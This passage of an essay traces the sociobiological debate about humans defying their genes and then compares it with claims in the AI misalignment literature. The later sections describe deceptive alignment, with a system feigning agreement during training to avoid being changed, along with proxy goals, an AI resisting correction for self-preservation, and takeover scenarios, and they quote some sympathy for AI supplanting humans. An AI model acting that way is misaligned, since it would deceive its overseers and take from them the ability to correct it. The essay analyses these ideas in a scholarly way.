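The neuroscientist Steven Rose, the psychologist Leon Kamin and the geneticist Richard Lewontin made an accusation of that kind in *Not in Our Genes* (1984). In their view, Dawkins and Wilson first argued that much human behaviour is innate, then faced the awkward question of whether criminals are responsible for their acts, and so added a free will that can overrule the genes. Rose and his colleagues called this a return to Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the body. They did not dispute premise 1 itself, since they thought genes explained far less than sociobiologists claimed.

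In a note to the 1989 edition, Dawkins answered that genes have only a statistical influence on behaviour. For example, a genetic variant might make people somewhat more likely to lose their tempers without making a particular person lose hers on a particular day. He pointed out that Rose and his colleagues presumably agreed that sexual desire had evolved, and presumably had no trouble curbing it when they had to, which nobody needs a soul to do.

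Dawkins was right that one process in a brain can restrain another and that both can have physical causes. He added that "we, that is our brains" are independent enough of our genes to rebel, but a brain's independence from genes isn't enough to make its decisions the person's own.

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent thought the idea of rebelling against one's own genes was a contradiction. Williams (1988), in *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective*, replied that people already do something like it when they dye their hair or have their tonsils out. They dislike something their genes helped to produce, and they change it. These examples show that the idea is not contradictory, but neither is much of a rebellion, because having one's tonsils out need not reduce the number of one's descendants, and dyeing one's hair may even help to attract a partner.

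### Who the rebels are

In *Gene-juggling* (1979), the British philosopher Mary Midgley complained that Dawkins urged his readers to upset their genes' designs but never explained who "we" are, or how we had escaped the forces that supposedly formed us. She also wondered how people without kindly feelings could have conceived of a generous society. In her view, memes made matters worse by adding a second barrier to freedom. Dawkins counted scientific theories as memes, so anyone who used a theory to free herself from memes would already have acquired another one.

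Midgley attacked premise 3, that the decision is the person's own, only in the form that Dawkins's views allowed him to hold. She herself thought that people have generous motives by nature. She compared surviving genes to travellers who have each crossed a terrible desert. We can infer that the travellers are strong, but not that they are selfish, even if they unknowingly used up water that would have saved others. She also borrowed a point from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler. A woman who helps a friend satisfies a desire of her own, but that doesn't make her selfish, because she wanted her friend to be better off.

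Dawkins (1981), in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, replied angrily that she had misunderstood how biologists use words. They call an act altruistic if it lowers the actor's chances of survival and raises another's, whatever the motive. By this definition, even an oak tree could be altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so let light reach nearby saplings. He said he disapproved of egoism and doubted that people's emotions are fundamentally selfish.

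That answers her complaint about selfish genes but not her question about "we", which Dawkins never took up in the article. She had not simply misread him about people, either. The sentences she printed in italics included his claim that "we are born selfish", which he asked readers to delete in 2006.

Dennett (1990) argued in *Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination* that there is no simple answer to whether people or their memes are in charge, a reply that Dawkins could have used. He raised the question after catching himself humming "It Takes Two to Tango", a tune he had never chosen and thought worse than silence. Some ideas spread even though the people who pass them on think them useless or harmful, but he hoped that most spread because people value them.

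But people also learned from others how to judge ideas. In a passage from *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* quoted in Brain Pickings' *Philosopher Daniel Dennett on Memes, Luck, Consciousness, and the Meaning of Life* (2012), Dennett concludes that the contest cannot be "memes versus us", because earlier memes helped make us who we are. He says the independent mind that protects itself from foreign ideas is a myth.

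This supports premise 3, provided we don't require a person to have formed her outlook without any outside influence. Suppose a woman decides against having children partly because of novels she read at school. The ideas came from other people, but they are now part of how she thinks. A person who had kept out every outside influence would have no language for asking the question and very little basis for answering it.

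The British psychologist Susan Blackmore rejects premise 3 altogether. *Waking from the Meme Dream* (1996) proposes that the self is a group of memes that have lasted because they protect one another. The idea that men and women are equally able might not spread far on its own, for example, but someone who says "I believe in equality" will argue with friends and march for it. Blackmore thinks nobody behind the "I" holds the belief, so she asks who is supposed to fight the memes, and she ended her book *The Meme Machine* (1999) with the words "there is no one to rebel."

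Her conclusion is stronger than her argument supports. She accepts that there is a body that says it believes in being nice to people, and that this body may or may not be nice. By the same reasoning, there is a body that wants a child, considers the consequences and takes the contraceptive pill. The case for defiance doesn't require an owner inside that body, just as a parliament can overrule its own earlier decision without a hidden member deciding for it.

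Blackmore also relies on a theory with little evidence behind it. Midgley objected that culture does not divide into units. Dennett anticipated later versions of this objection by defining memes as the smallest elements that people copy reliably, but such elements are hard to identify in a belief or a moral principle. In 1989 Dawkins himself was unsure whether culture allows real Darwinian selection, and described his aims regarding culture as "modest almost to vanishing point".

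### Wilson's leash

Wilson accepted that culture can lead people away from what would spread their genes, but he thought there was a limit to how far. In *On Human Nature* (1978) he wrote that "the genes hold culture on a leash". He said the leash was very long, but that the effects of people's values on the human gene pool would inevitably limit which values could last. For example, if a new value leads most people to have few children, selection should favour any genes that help people resist it.

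A value can also spread faster than selection removes the people who hold it. Williams (1988), in *Reply to Comments on "Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective"*, noted that if people pass an idea to one another quickly enough, its effect on how many children they have hardly matters. Suppose 100 believers raise only 50 children, all of whom keep the belief. If the believers also persuade 60 children from other families, the next generation will contain 110 believers. A gene that reduced family size as much could not spread to children from other families, so the number of its copies would fall by half.

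The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson replied to Wilson in *Not by Genes Alone* (2005). They accepted that genes hold culture on a leash, but described the dog on the end of it as large, clever and independent, so that it is hard to tell who is leading whom. They argued that selection favoured learning from others because it takes much less effort than finding everything out for oneself. A learner who tested each belief before adopting it would lose most of this advantage, so people have remained open to some beliefs that lead them to have fewer descendants. Culture can also affect which genes spread. After people began to keep animals for milk, genetic variants that allow adults to digest it became common in several parts of the world.

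Wilson may be right about the long run, but selection usually takes many generations, and the person in premise 2 has to decide within one lifetime. She can still follow her way of life even if it is bound to die out in two thousand years.

### Natural selection as an enemy

Williams thought people should defy their genes, and he argued for it more passionately than anyone since Huxley, whom he thought too mild. Huxley had written of nature's moral indifference. Williams replied that "indifference" fits lightning but not a rattlesnake, whose fangs work as weapons. He called natural selection grossly immoral in the same sense that a pacifist calls war immoral. A pacifist can object to what war regularly does to people without supposing that anybody planned it.

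Williams's evidence was a long list of cruelties. Among the langur monkeys that the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy studied in India, a male who takes over a group of females may kill their unweaned infants. A nursing mother is less likely to ovulate, so the death of her infant lets her conceive again sooner, and she then accepts the killer as a mate. In one colony of ground squirrels, other ground squirrels killed about 8 per cent of the young. Williams compared such killings with murders in Houston, apparently the most murderous large American city at the time. At its homicide rate of 0.0003 per person per year, someone would have to watch ten residents for three centuries to have a good chance of seeing one murder. Biologists who watch a wild animal population for a thousand hours tend to record a killing.

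Williams argued that such a process could produce people who object to it because selection, though immensely powerful, is "abysmally stupid" and can't foresee what else people will do with an ability. His example was the human hand, which can turn a doorknob partly because distant ancestors needed to grip branches and rotate their bodies as they swung. Similarly, people evolved to manipulate one another and to suspect manipulation, and they now use these skills to appeal for charity and to see through propaganda.

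Williams also argued for premise 4, that spreading one's genes is not in itself a reason to do anything. Each person's combination of genes is new, and it matters greatly to her because it helped to form her body and mind. But he saw "no conceivable justification" for caring how many copies of each gene exist in the distant future. He told readers to be suspicious even of the feelings involved in family life and group loyalty, since these serve narrow genetic interests.

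Premise 4 is easier to defend than the rest of Williams's position, and it doesn't depend on his list of cruelties. Even if selection had produced only peaceful animals, the spread of a gene would still not in itself benefit anyone. The premise is also consistent with a woman wanting many children because she loves children, since her reason is that love, regardless of its effect on her genes.

The journal *Zygon* published several replies in the same issue. In *Response to Williams*, the philosopher Ruse (1988) turned the old objection to Huxley, that conscience evolved too, into a dilemma. If evolution's products are evil, the moral sense is suspect, and Williams should not rely on it to condemn the others. If the moral sense is good, evolution can produce good things and may have produced others. Ruse also denied any moral difference between lightning and a snake that strikes blindly.

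Williams replied that morality was an "accidental capability" produced by a process that normally works against it. This is coherent, since a bad process can have a good by-product, as when army surgeons learn techniques in wartime that later save civilians. But we judge those techniques to be good by standards that don't come from war. Williams had no comparable way to show that morality was a good by-product rather than another adaptation.

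Ruse thought morality was an adaptation. He described it as a kind of game that genes lock people into playing because cooperation helped their ancestors reproduce, and he thought the game needed no justification from outside. People are right to fight disease under the game's rules, which forbid them to let others suffer. If Ruse is correct, premise 5 holds in a modest form, because moral values give people reasons, but only as players of the game. Someone who acts on those values against another desire would then be using one product of selection to resist another.

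In *Comments on George Williams's Essay on Morality and Nature*, Hrdy (1988) doubted that anyone could judge nature from outside. She described male baboons that attack a female for challenging one of their female friends. The friend could call this loyalty, while the victim would call it vindictive. When a female mates with a second male, her first partner might see adultery, but she may be reducing the chance that the second male will kill her infants. Hrdy argued that human morality has similar biases. For example, people admire those who nurture children but not those who nurture tadpoles.

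She also questioned premise 2, at least as a plan for a whole life. She expected few people to have the will to fight a war against natural selection for long, and thought the rest would regard them with wonder and puzzlement. This seems right about Williams's war, but smaller acts of defiance take much less willpower, because a couple who use contraception have plenty of other desires that give them reason to use it.

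### De Waal's charge of veneer

The Dutch primatologist Frans de Waal thought Huxley, Williams and Dawkins were wrong about human nature. In *Primates and Philosophers* (2006) he called their view *veneer theory*, because it treats morality as a thin layer that people have added over their selfish animal nature. He argued that morality grew out of social feelings that humans share with other primates.

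De Waal had often seen chimpanzees put an arm around the loser of a fight they had only watched. He also cited a 1964 experiment in which rhesus monkeys could get food by pulling a chain that gave another monkey an electric shock. One monkey stopped pulling for five days and another for twelve, though they went hungry. Midgley had used similar evidence against Dawkins, quoting the primatologist Jane Goodall's description of chimpanzees that followed their attackers and held out a hand until the attacker touched or embraced them.

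The monkeys may have cared about the other animal or just hated seeing and hearing its pain, but either way they behaved as if they cared about more than food.

De Waal's charge fits Williams well but Dawkins less well, since Dawkins had denied in 1981 that people's emotions are basically selfish. In *The God Delusion* (2006) he suggested that kindness to strangers is a rule of thumb left over from life in small groups, where most of the people one met were relatives or could return a favour. He compared it to sexual desire, which persists when a couple use contraception. On this account, a person who helps a stranger may not have to overrule her evolved feelings, because she is acting on one that no longer does much for her genes. This is hard to reconcile with his remark in 1976 that disinterested altruism "has no place in nature".

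Starting from a view like de Waal's, the theologian Cobb (1988) had already argued in *Befriending an Amoral Nature* that people should stop treating their concern for relatives as an obstacle to justice and try to extend the feeling of kinship to all of humanity. Williams agreed that this would take constant effort. He also reminded Cobb that the same selection that favours kindness to one's own children also favours neglect of stepchildren.

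De Waal's book includes replies from philosophers who accepted most of his evidence but thought his account was incomplete. Philip Kitcher pointed out that a chimpanzee with both kind and selfish impulses may simply act on whichever is stronger, whereas humans have found ways to settle such conflicts, such as rules they expect one another to follow. Christine Korsgaard argued that only humans can ask whether a motive gives them a good reason to act. So de Waal denies an assumption that often accompanies the case for defiance, that the evolved desires are the bad ones, but he does not refute the case itself. People can also defy their evolved desires for the worse, since the kind impulse is sometimes the older one and they reason themselves out of it.

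### Where reasoning leads

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer also replied to de Waal. He agreed that many moral feelings are old, but he attributed impartial concern for strangers largely to reason, and thought the idea of a veneer was partly true of it. He had made the case in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), where he likened reasoning to an escalator that rises out of sight, since people who start to reason may reach conclusions they never meant to reach.

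Williams summarises how people might begin to reason from a wider point of view. As they deal with more groups, they have to offer reasons that more of them can accept. For example, a chief of the Eastern Mohawks who wants a trade agreement with the Western Mohawks can't win them over by saying that it would be good for him, or even for his own people. He has to argue that it would benefit all Mohawks. Plato similarly urged the Greeks to consider the welfare of all Greeks, not only that of Athenians.

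People may have evolved to give reasons because it helped them get on with their neighbours, and then followed those reasons to conclusions that do not help their genes spread. Selection need not have favoured that last step. Similarly, someone who learns to count so that she can keep track of her goats may go on to prove that there is no largest prime number, though the proof does not help her look after them.

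The comparison with counting is imperfect, though, because anyone who thinks there is a largest prime has made a mistake, whereas the two chiefs could agree to raid a third tribe without contradicting themselves. Consistency requires them to treat similar people alike, but it doesn't determine whether belonging to their tribe is a relevant difference. Something else, such as sympathy or the habit of imagining oneself in another's place, has to persuade them that it isn't.

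Singer and Williams also disagreed about anonymous blood donors. Singer thought they displayed an altruism that evolution could not explain. Williams accepted that selection would not favour giving blood to strangers, but thought it could favour the ability to talk others into giving. He called the donor a victim of manipulation, in biological terms, though he plainly approved of the donations.

Singer also thought that if a moral intuition has a biological explanation, people should be less ready to treat it as self-evident. An obvious candidate is the intuition that one's own child matters more than any other child. Williams quoted this argument with approval, but neither clearly explained why the same suspicion should not apply to their own values.

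### Street's Darwinian dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the American philosopher Sharon Street pressed that point against *realists* about value, who hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Street started from the plausible claim that selection has greatly influenced what people value. For instance, nearly everyone sees their children's survival as a reason to do things, and ancestors who did not would probably have left few descendants.

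She then asked the realist how this influence relates to the independent truths about value.

- One answer is that there is no relation. In that case selection has pushed people's values about with no regard to the truth, and Street compared them to a sailor who wants to reach Bermuda but lets the wind and tides decide the course. He might arrive, but only by remarkable luck.
- The other answer is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise the truths. Street thought this a poor scientific explanation. Parents who care for their children tend to have surviving children, and this is so whether or not caring for them is truly good. The truth does no work in the explanation.

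Street argued that people cannot reflect on their values and throw out only those that selection distorted, because they can test one value only by relying on others, which selection has also influenced. She concluded that realism is false and that what is valuable ultimately depends on the attitudes of those who value things.

Her argument counts against premise 5 only if the premise means that a person's values match a truth independent of everyone's attitudes. Williams seems to have meant this when he condemned nature. On Street's own view, what a woman cares about can give her good reason to stay childless, even though selection has influenced what she cares about. The dilemma doesn't support obeying one's genes either. Genes have no attitudes, and the belief that one ought to have many children is among the easiest to explain by selection.

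Singer answered Street in a 2012 paper with the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. They argued that selection does not readily explain the principle that everyone's good counts equally, since people who lived by it would give up advantages to strangers. They inferred that people reached the principle by reasoning and that it escapes Street's dilemma. But a belief that helps no one's genes can still be false. Preachers and parents might have extended an evolved sympathy into a universal principle, which would explain the principle without anyone having detected a truth.

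### Ranking one's own desires

If people have to start from what they care about, they still need to decide what to do when those things conflict. In 1971, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt approached this problem by distinguishing first-order desires, which are desires for something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or act on a desire. An unwilling drug addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. If he takes the drug, he acts against his own will in a way that a willing addict does not. Frankfurt called someone who doesn't care which of his desires wins a *wanton*.

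Stanovich adopted this to separate a person's goals from those of their genes. Philosophy for Life's *Keith Stanovich and The Robot's Rebellion* reports his view that people can "prefer to prefer" something, and that the desires they have examined are self-chosen in a way that their other desires are not. The man who risks his job and marriage for an affair wanted it, but if he also wished that the desire would not move him, Stanovich can say that the affair went against his own goals, though it may have served his genes.

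In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is only another desire, and that Frankfurt had not explained why it should count as what the person really wants when a first-order desire does not. One could ask whether the addict wants to want to give up the drug, and then whether the addict wants to have that desire, and so on, without ever reaching a desire that settles what the addict really wants.

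Stanovich discusses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, which is a good test of whether a person's higher-order values should always override her first-order desires. Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, but he feels guilty because he grew up among people who regard this as theft. He believes he ought to want to turn Jim in. That belief is the higher-order one, yet almost every reader hopes that his affection for Jim will win. Blackmore reports Stanovich's explanation that Huck took over his ideas about slavery without ever reflecting on them. A person therefore has to examine her higher-order values as well. She has no neutral standpoint from which to do this, so she can only use some of them to revise the others until they fit together better.

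Consistency is not enough, since a fanatic may have brought all his desires into line with his cause. Stanovich partly answers this objection by advising people to prefer ideas that reflect reality, and to avoid any that resist evaluation or would prevent them from taking up others later. These rules would exclude much fanaticism. They are also values that a person has to care about already, and premise 5, at least as Street would understand it, is only that this is true of any value.

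Philosophy for Life adds that most ancient Greek philosophers also wanted reason to govern desire, but thought that people who achieved this were fulfilling their nature. Stanovich calls much the same achievement a rebellion. The two views differ mainly in whether "nature" means what a human being can become or what selection favoured.

Under the theory in *How the Mind Works* (1997), Pinker's choice to remain childless could not be a rebellion against his genes, although he spoke of telling them to jump in the lake. Pinker denied that genes are puppet-masters and held that people enjoy health, sex, friends and children for their own sake. He added that what people evolved to do does not determine what would make them happy or good.

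So when Pinker chose his friends and his work over children, he ranked some of his own enjoyments above another, as everyone must. His choice relies on premise 4 and on his caring about friends and work, but it doesn't require him to condemn nature or to have an inner self that genes and culture never shaped. A sceptic can still say that one evolved desire merely beat another, and Pinker could agree, because he never claimed that his desires came from anywhere else.

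## Which claims about AI misalignment were already there

Papers about AI have since used decisions like Pinker's as an example. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) observed that people generally don't care how common their genes are, and that someone who decides against children may be doing very badly by evolution's standard. They used this example to explain how a trained AI system might pursue something its developers never wanted. Biologists and philosophers had been writing about organisms in similar terms for decades, so how much of the argument about AI had they already made?

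This section counts a later claim as *present* in the earlier literature only if an earlier author described the same mechanism, meaning the same steps leading to the outcome. A claim is *partly present* if some steps are missing, and *absent* if there is only a similar image. Similar images are easy to find and prove little. Butler, Hoyle and Lem, for example, all wrote about machines that escape somebody's control, for quite different reasons. A claim that passes this test can still be false of AI systems, which may differ from organisms in ways that matter.

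### Selected for one thing, pursuing another

Developers choose a measure of success for a modern AI system, such as points in a game, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to raise the score. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what training selected a system to do from any goal the system itself pursues. Their simplest example is a bottle cap. Somebody chose its shape to keep water in the bottle, but the cap isn't trying to do that.

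Many trained networks may be like the cap, but training might also produce a network that searches through possible plans and picks those that do best by some standard of its own. Because training depends only on the network's behaviour, this standard can differ from the developers' measure as long as both lead to the same behaviour.

Dawkins described much the same arrangement in 1976. Selection favoured brains that learn and plan, and the planning serves a list of rewards that doesn't include genes. Tooby and Cosmides generalised the argument in 1990, so the claim was clearly already there. But their organism runs many separate mechanisms and may have no overall aim, whereas Hubinger and colleagues worried mainly about a planner with one explicit goal. Hubinger's group conceded that it was unclear whether searching through plans is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent goals.

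They offered their comparison with evolution as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a thing can happen. They did not expect it to survive close scrutiny. Others have debated even this limited use. In the discussion of *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, an online post about whether fitness is evolution's "objective", one participant agreed that "objective" was sloppy shorthand but still thought natural selection was a reasonable analogy. Symons had objected to similar language in 1990, when he denied that people in new surroundings had gone off any track.

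### Proxies that fail in new conditions

Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a system to find the door in a maze, where every door is red. The system could score perfectly by learning to reach doors or by learning to reach red things. If the developers then put it in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may navigate competently to the red objects.

Beavers make a similar mistake. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger from AI. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, in the book's online companion, reports that beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced.

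The claim about proxies was also already there, with much the same examples. Dawkins wrote about saccharine and contraception. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a summary of the 2025 book's argument, lists ice cream, sucralose and sex with contraception.

The explanations also match. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to work out that doing so might slightly reduce its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain doesn't need to make that calculation. Tooby and Cosmides had already made the same point when they wrote that an act's effects on fitness lie too far in the future for an animal to perceive.

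Biologists had no reason to consider how a developer might rule out the wrong goals in advance. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a system in deliberately awkward environments, chosen so that every tempting proxy fails somewhere. A few blue doors would expose the maze-runner. But there may be a great many proxies. Suppose, as a crude measure, that training finds a goal more easily the fewer binary digits it takes to write down. If the intended goal takes *n* digits, the number of shorter strings is

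**1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1**

so a goal of 10 digits has about a thousand simpler rivals and a goal of 20 digits has about a million. The count exaggerates the work, because many strings would describe no sensible goal and one awkward maze can expose many proxies at once. It does show why a complicated goal, such as acting in people's real interests, would be much harder to pin down than "reach a door".

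Some proxies also persist because they are nearly impossible to distinguish from the real goal during training. If pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else lights it, a system whose goal is light and one whose goal is pressing buttons will both press the button as often as they can.

### Preparing a system in advance

Hubinger and colleagues point out that training can change a system's behaviour only after the system has acted. Once training ends, the developers' measure of success has no further effect on what the system does. A planner, by contrast, can respond to a new situation at once.

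Dawkins had put genes in this position with his chess programmer and his Andromedans, and had concluded that their instructions must be general and leave the details to the brain. Hubinger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a small model. They measure the effort of finding good behaviour in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates still under consideration. Training has *P* bits to spend on *N* situations that each need a different response. It can prepare the responses directly, or it can spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a planner that contributes *x* bits of its own in whatever situation it meets. The total for each situation is

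**(P − f(x)) / N + x**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *P* is 1,000 and that a planner needs 20 bits of training for each bit it can contribute. Using all of *P* on a planner then provides 50 bits in each situation, whether there are 10 situations or 100. Prepared responses alone provide 100 bits for each of 10 situations, but only 10 bits for each of 100. So training in a varied world should tend to produce planners, just as Dawkins thought a varied world favoured brains that could learn and simulate.

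The claim that the maker can't correct the system in real time was therefore already there, but only as a claim about the training process. It is much less true of developers. Genes can't watch an animal and decide to stop it, and the Andromedans were on a different planet from their computer. Developers can often watch a running system, switch it off and retrain it, unless it acts too quickly or somewhere they can't see.

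### Greater ability and the gap between goals

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that an AI system's abilities will at some point extend far beyond its training conditions, but its good behaviour won't. He bases this on human evolution. Apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and both helped to spread their genes. When their descendants became clever enough to reason about fitness, they didn't start doing either for its sake, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

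Soares attributes the difference to a common structure that abilities have and goals lack. A system can learn the same ways of thinking accurately from many different tasks, much as the same arithmetic applies to apples and coins, so a system that improves at one task is likely to improve at others. Nothing similar pulls its goals towards what the developers want, because accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal. He also expects a more capable system to find reasons to get round the restraints its developers trained into it, since these would often stop it from achieving its goal.

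Earlier authors made parts of the claim that ability generally outruns agreement with the maker. Stanovich argued that genes which leave more to the brain allow its interests to conflict with theirs. Singer thought that reasoning, once begun, may carry people well beyond the uses for which it evolved. But neither argued for the general claim, and Dawkins's account of evolution partly suggests the opposite. He expected improving brains to come closer to following a single instruction to keep the genes alive, and an animal with that instruction would serve its genes better as it became cleverer.

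It is also less secure than the claim about proxies. Soares says he is mostly summarising his position, without arguing for it in full, and he calls human evolution the one real example we have of intelligence being developed. A reader of his post asked why raising a child shouldn't count as another, and pointed out that any solution would have to exploit some difference between AI development and evolution, so the human example can't show which proposals will fail. Soares accepts that developers have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee the difficulty and adjust the training.

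### Understanding a goal without adopting it

Yudkowsky and Soares's companion page describes an imaginary squirrel that wants only to pass on its genes. It hides nuts because it has worked out that winter is cold, that it must eat to live and that it must live to mate. Such a squirrel might do better than a real one, but it would need a sophisticated brain, and its ancestors had to survive many winters before any brain could reason this way. Selection therefore favoured an urge to hide nuts. In an essay on Read the Sequences, a website that collects his writing, Yudkowsky argues similarly that people have had the idea of natural selection for less than two centuries, so the idea could hardly have supplied the motives they evolved.

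People who do understand the idea keep their old motives. Soares notes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to stop enjoying good meals and eat only when it would help them reproduce. Hubinger and colleagues describe the equivalent in an AI system. Training may build the developers' goal into what the system pursues, or the system may learn about that goal as a fact about the world.

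Writers before the AI risk literature also claimed that people can know what selection favoured without wanting it. Dawkins's call to rebel assumed that his readers would understand what selection had favoured and do something else. Tooby and Cosmides explained that they could because predicting that an act will lead to children doesn't make anyone want children. Williams went further and denied that this understanding gives a person any reason to care about the spread of her genes.

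The table gives the verdicts on these five claims and on three others that look newer.

| Later claim about an AI system | Closest earlier passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It need not share the goal it was selected for | Dawkins (1976) on rewards; Tooby and Cosmides (1990) | Present |
| It pursues proxies that fail in new conditions | Dawkins (1976) on saccharine; Tooby and Cosmides (1990) | Present |
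| Its maker cannot correct it in real time | Dawkins (1976) on slow protein production | Present, for the training process |
| Greater ability widens the gap | Stanovich (2004) on the long leash | Partly present |
| It can understand the intended goal and not adopt it | Dawkins (1976) on rebellion; Williams (1988) | Present |
| It feigns agreement during training | Hoyle and Elliot's computer (1961) | Absent |
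| It resists correction in order to achieve its goal | Dennett's robot (1987) | Partly present |
| It endangers its maker | Dennett's robot (1987) | Partly present |

### Feigned agreement

Hubinger and colleagues use the term *deceptive alignment* for a system that behaves as its developers want only so that they won't change it. In their example, the developers want a system to go to corner A of a grid, but it has come to want corner B. It will run five times, and the developers can alter it only after each of the first two runs, which are training. If it goes to B on the first run, they will change its goal, and it will have reached B once. If it goes to A on both training runs, they will leave it alone, and it can then go to B three times.

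A system would do this only if it cares about what happens after its parameters next change, knows that it is being judged during training, has some idea of the standard, and expects the threat of change to end. Hubinger and colleagues cautioned that these conditions may be possible without being likely.

The computer in *A for Andromeda* comes closest. It hides its reasons for giving the British government useful inventions, including a defence against missiles, and officials protect it while it gains power. But nobody in the story is training it. Its enemies can destroy it, and eventually one of them does, but they have no process that would replace its goals if it misbehaved. Other robots may deceive Dennett's robot about their intentions, but it has no reason to deceive the sleeper, who is unconscious and can't check on it.

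Feigned agreement during training has no obvious equivalent in evolution, because selection depends on how many copies of its genes an animal leaves, whatever its reasons. An invented equivalent would be a woman who hopes that people will one day stop having children and thinks that her own indifference to babies is partly genetic. She realises that selection will remove the genes involved if people like her stay childless, so she has ten children to keep those genes common until the time comes to stop. Feigned agreement during training is absent from the earlier authors' work, and none of them seems to have described anyone like this woman.

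### Resistance and danger to the maker

The usual argument for expecting an AI system to resist correction is *instrumental convergence*. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) explains that a sufficiently intelligent system might try to preserve itself because this helps with almost any goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." By the same reasoning, a system might resist having its goal changed, because it would then stop pursuing the original one.

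Dennett's story contains half of the idea that a robot would prevent its owner from changing its mission because the change would defeat the mission. His robot looks after itself as a means of getting the sleeper to 2401, but the sleeper never wakes up to correct it. Stanovich's robot comes closer to resisting its maker when it refuses the larger container's offer, but it refuses because it values its survival for its own sake. Nobody combined the two stories to form the whole idea.

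Dennett's robot can also endanger its sleeping maker, who may die if other robots persuade it to serve another cause. A person who defies their genes does them much less harm. A childless woman's genes leave fewer copies, but they can't suffer, and most of the same variants survive in other people. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a system far more capable than humanity will pursue a goal that seems pointless to us, and that people will die out as a side effect. Dennett's robot can also betray its maker, but it is one machine among many equals and threatens only one person.

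*A for Andromeda* is a weaker precedent than it first appears. British scientists build a computer that nearly takes over their world, but the Andromedans designed it, and as far as the first story shows, it is doing what they wanted. In the sequel, the hero discovers why the Andromedans sent the message and how to bring the machine under human control. The scientists' mistake was to build a machine that served somebody else, which is closer to running a stranger's program than to training a system whose goals come out wrong.

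### Documented borrowing

The same mechanism can appear in two texts without the later author having taken it from the earlier one, but in one case the borrowing is explicit. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* opens with Tooby and Cosmides's sentence almost word for word and cites their 1992 chapter at the end.

The essay is about people and doesn't mention AI. Yudkowsky's main illustration is a screwdriver. Its designer had screws in mind, but that intention is not part of the screwdriver, which won't change shape to fit a different screw. A murderer may use it as a weapon, and a child may later use it as a chisel. Similarly, people like sugar because their ancestors who liked it had children, but that history is not a goal inside the taste bud. Yudkowsky adds that a person who really wanted to maximize her genes' fitness would never eat a cookie unless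 she was starving.

Hubinger and colleagues say in a note that earlier writers on AI called systems like the paper's planner "optimization daemons", a term that came out of discussions about humans and evolution. The paper replaced the term because Hubinger and colleagues thought it made people imagine something too human. So people were comparing AI with evolution before 2019, though the note doesn't name the biologists the earlier writers had read.

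There is no comparable evidence that any of these authors took the idea of a maker who cannot intervene from Dawkins's chess programmer, or the idea of a disloyal machine from Dennett's robot. Many of them have probably read *The Selfish Gene*, but anyone who thinks about contraception and evolution for long enough could come up with the same examples.

### Which side to take

The earlier authors wanted the rebel to win. Dawkins urged his readers to rebel, Williams called natural selection immoral, and Stanovich asked his readers to see the capsule story from the robot's side. In writing about AI, by contrast, people are in the position of the sleeper in that story, and the rebel endangers them.

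On a single page, Yudkowsky and Soares warn developers not to repeat evolution's error and say, in the last note, that people should celebrate evolution's clumsiness because it brought creatures who value love into the universe. These positions are consistent because Yudkowsky and Soares judge both cases by what people care about. By that standard, evolution's failure was lucky and a similar failure by AI developers would not be. But the human example then shows only that such failures are bad for the maker's goals, not that they are bad in general.

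Some people in the field sympathize with AI that would rebel against humans. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if AI systems took over and humans were not the final form of intelligent life. It also cites a report that Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

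Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they care about minds of every kind and would like people to build superintelligent AI one day, but they object to handing the future to the first one built. They think it may not be conscious and, even if it is, would probably not want a universe full of varied, flourishing minds. It might use all the available resources for its own purposes, leaving none for any other civilisation within its reach. They regard killing everyone alive as a grotesque tragedy in any case.

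The doubt about consciousness also affects the comparison with Stanovich's robot, since readers sympathize with the robot partly because they suppose it would mind losing its remaining years.

### Domesticated machines

In the arguments so far, the AI system corresponds to an organism. Training builds it, as selection builds a body, and the worry is that it will have goals of its own. In Dawkins's terms, this is a fear of AI systems as vehicles. Other writers fear them as replicators. They expect systems to be copied, altered and discarded over many generations, and they think the ones best at spreading will take over. This second fear requires a population of systems, while a single badly trained system would be enough to justify the first.

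The replicator fear is the older of the two. Butler wrote in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. The best-known recent defender of this fear is the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition would favour selfish and power-seeking AI systems.

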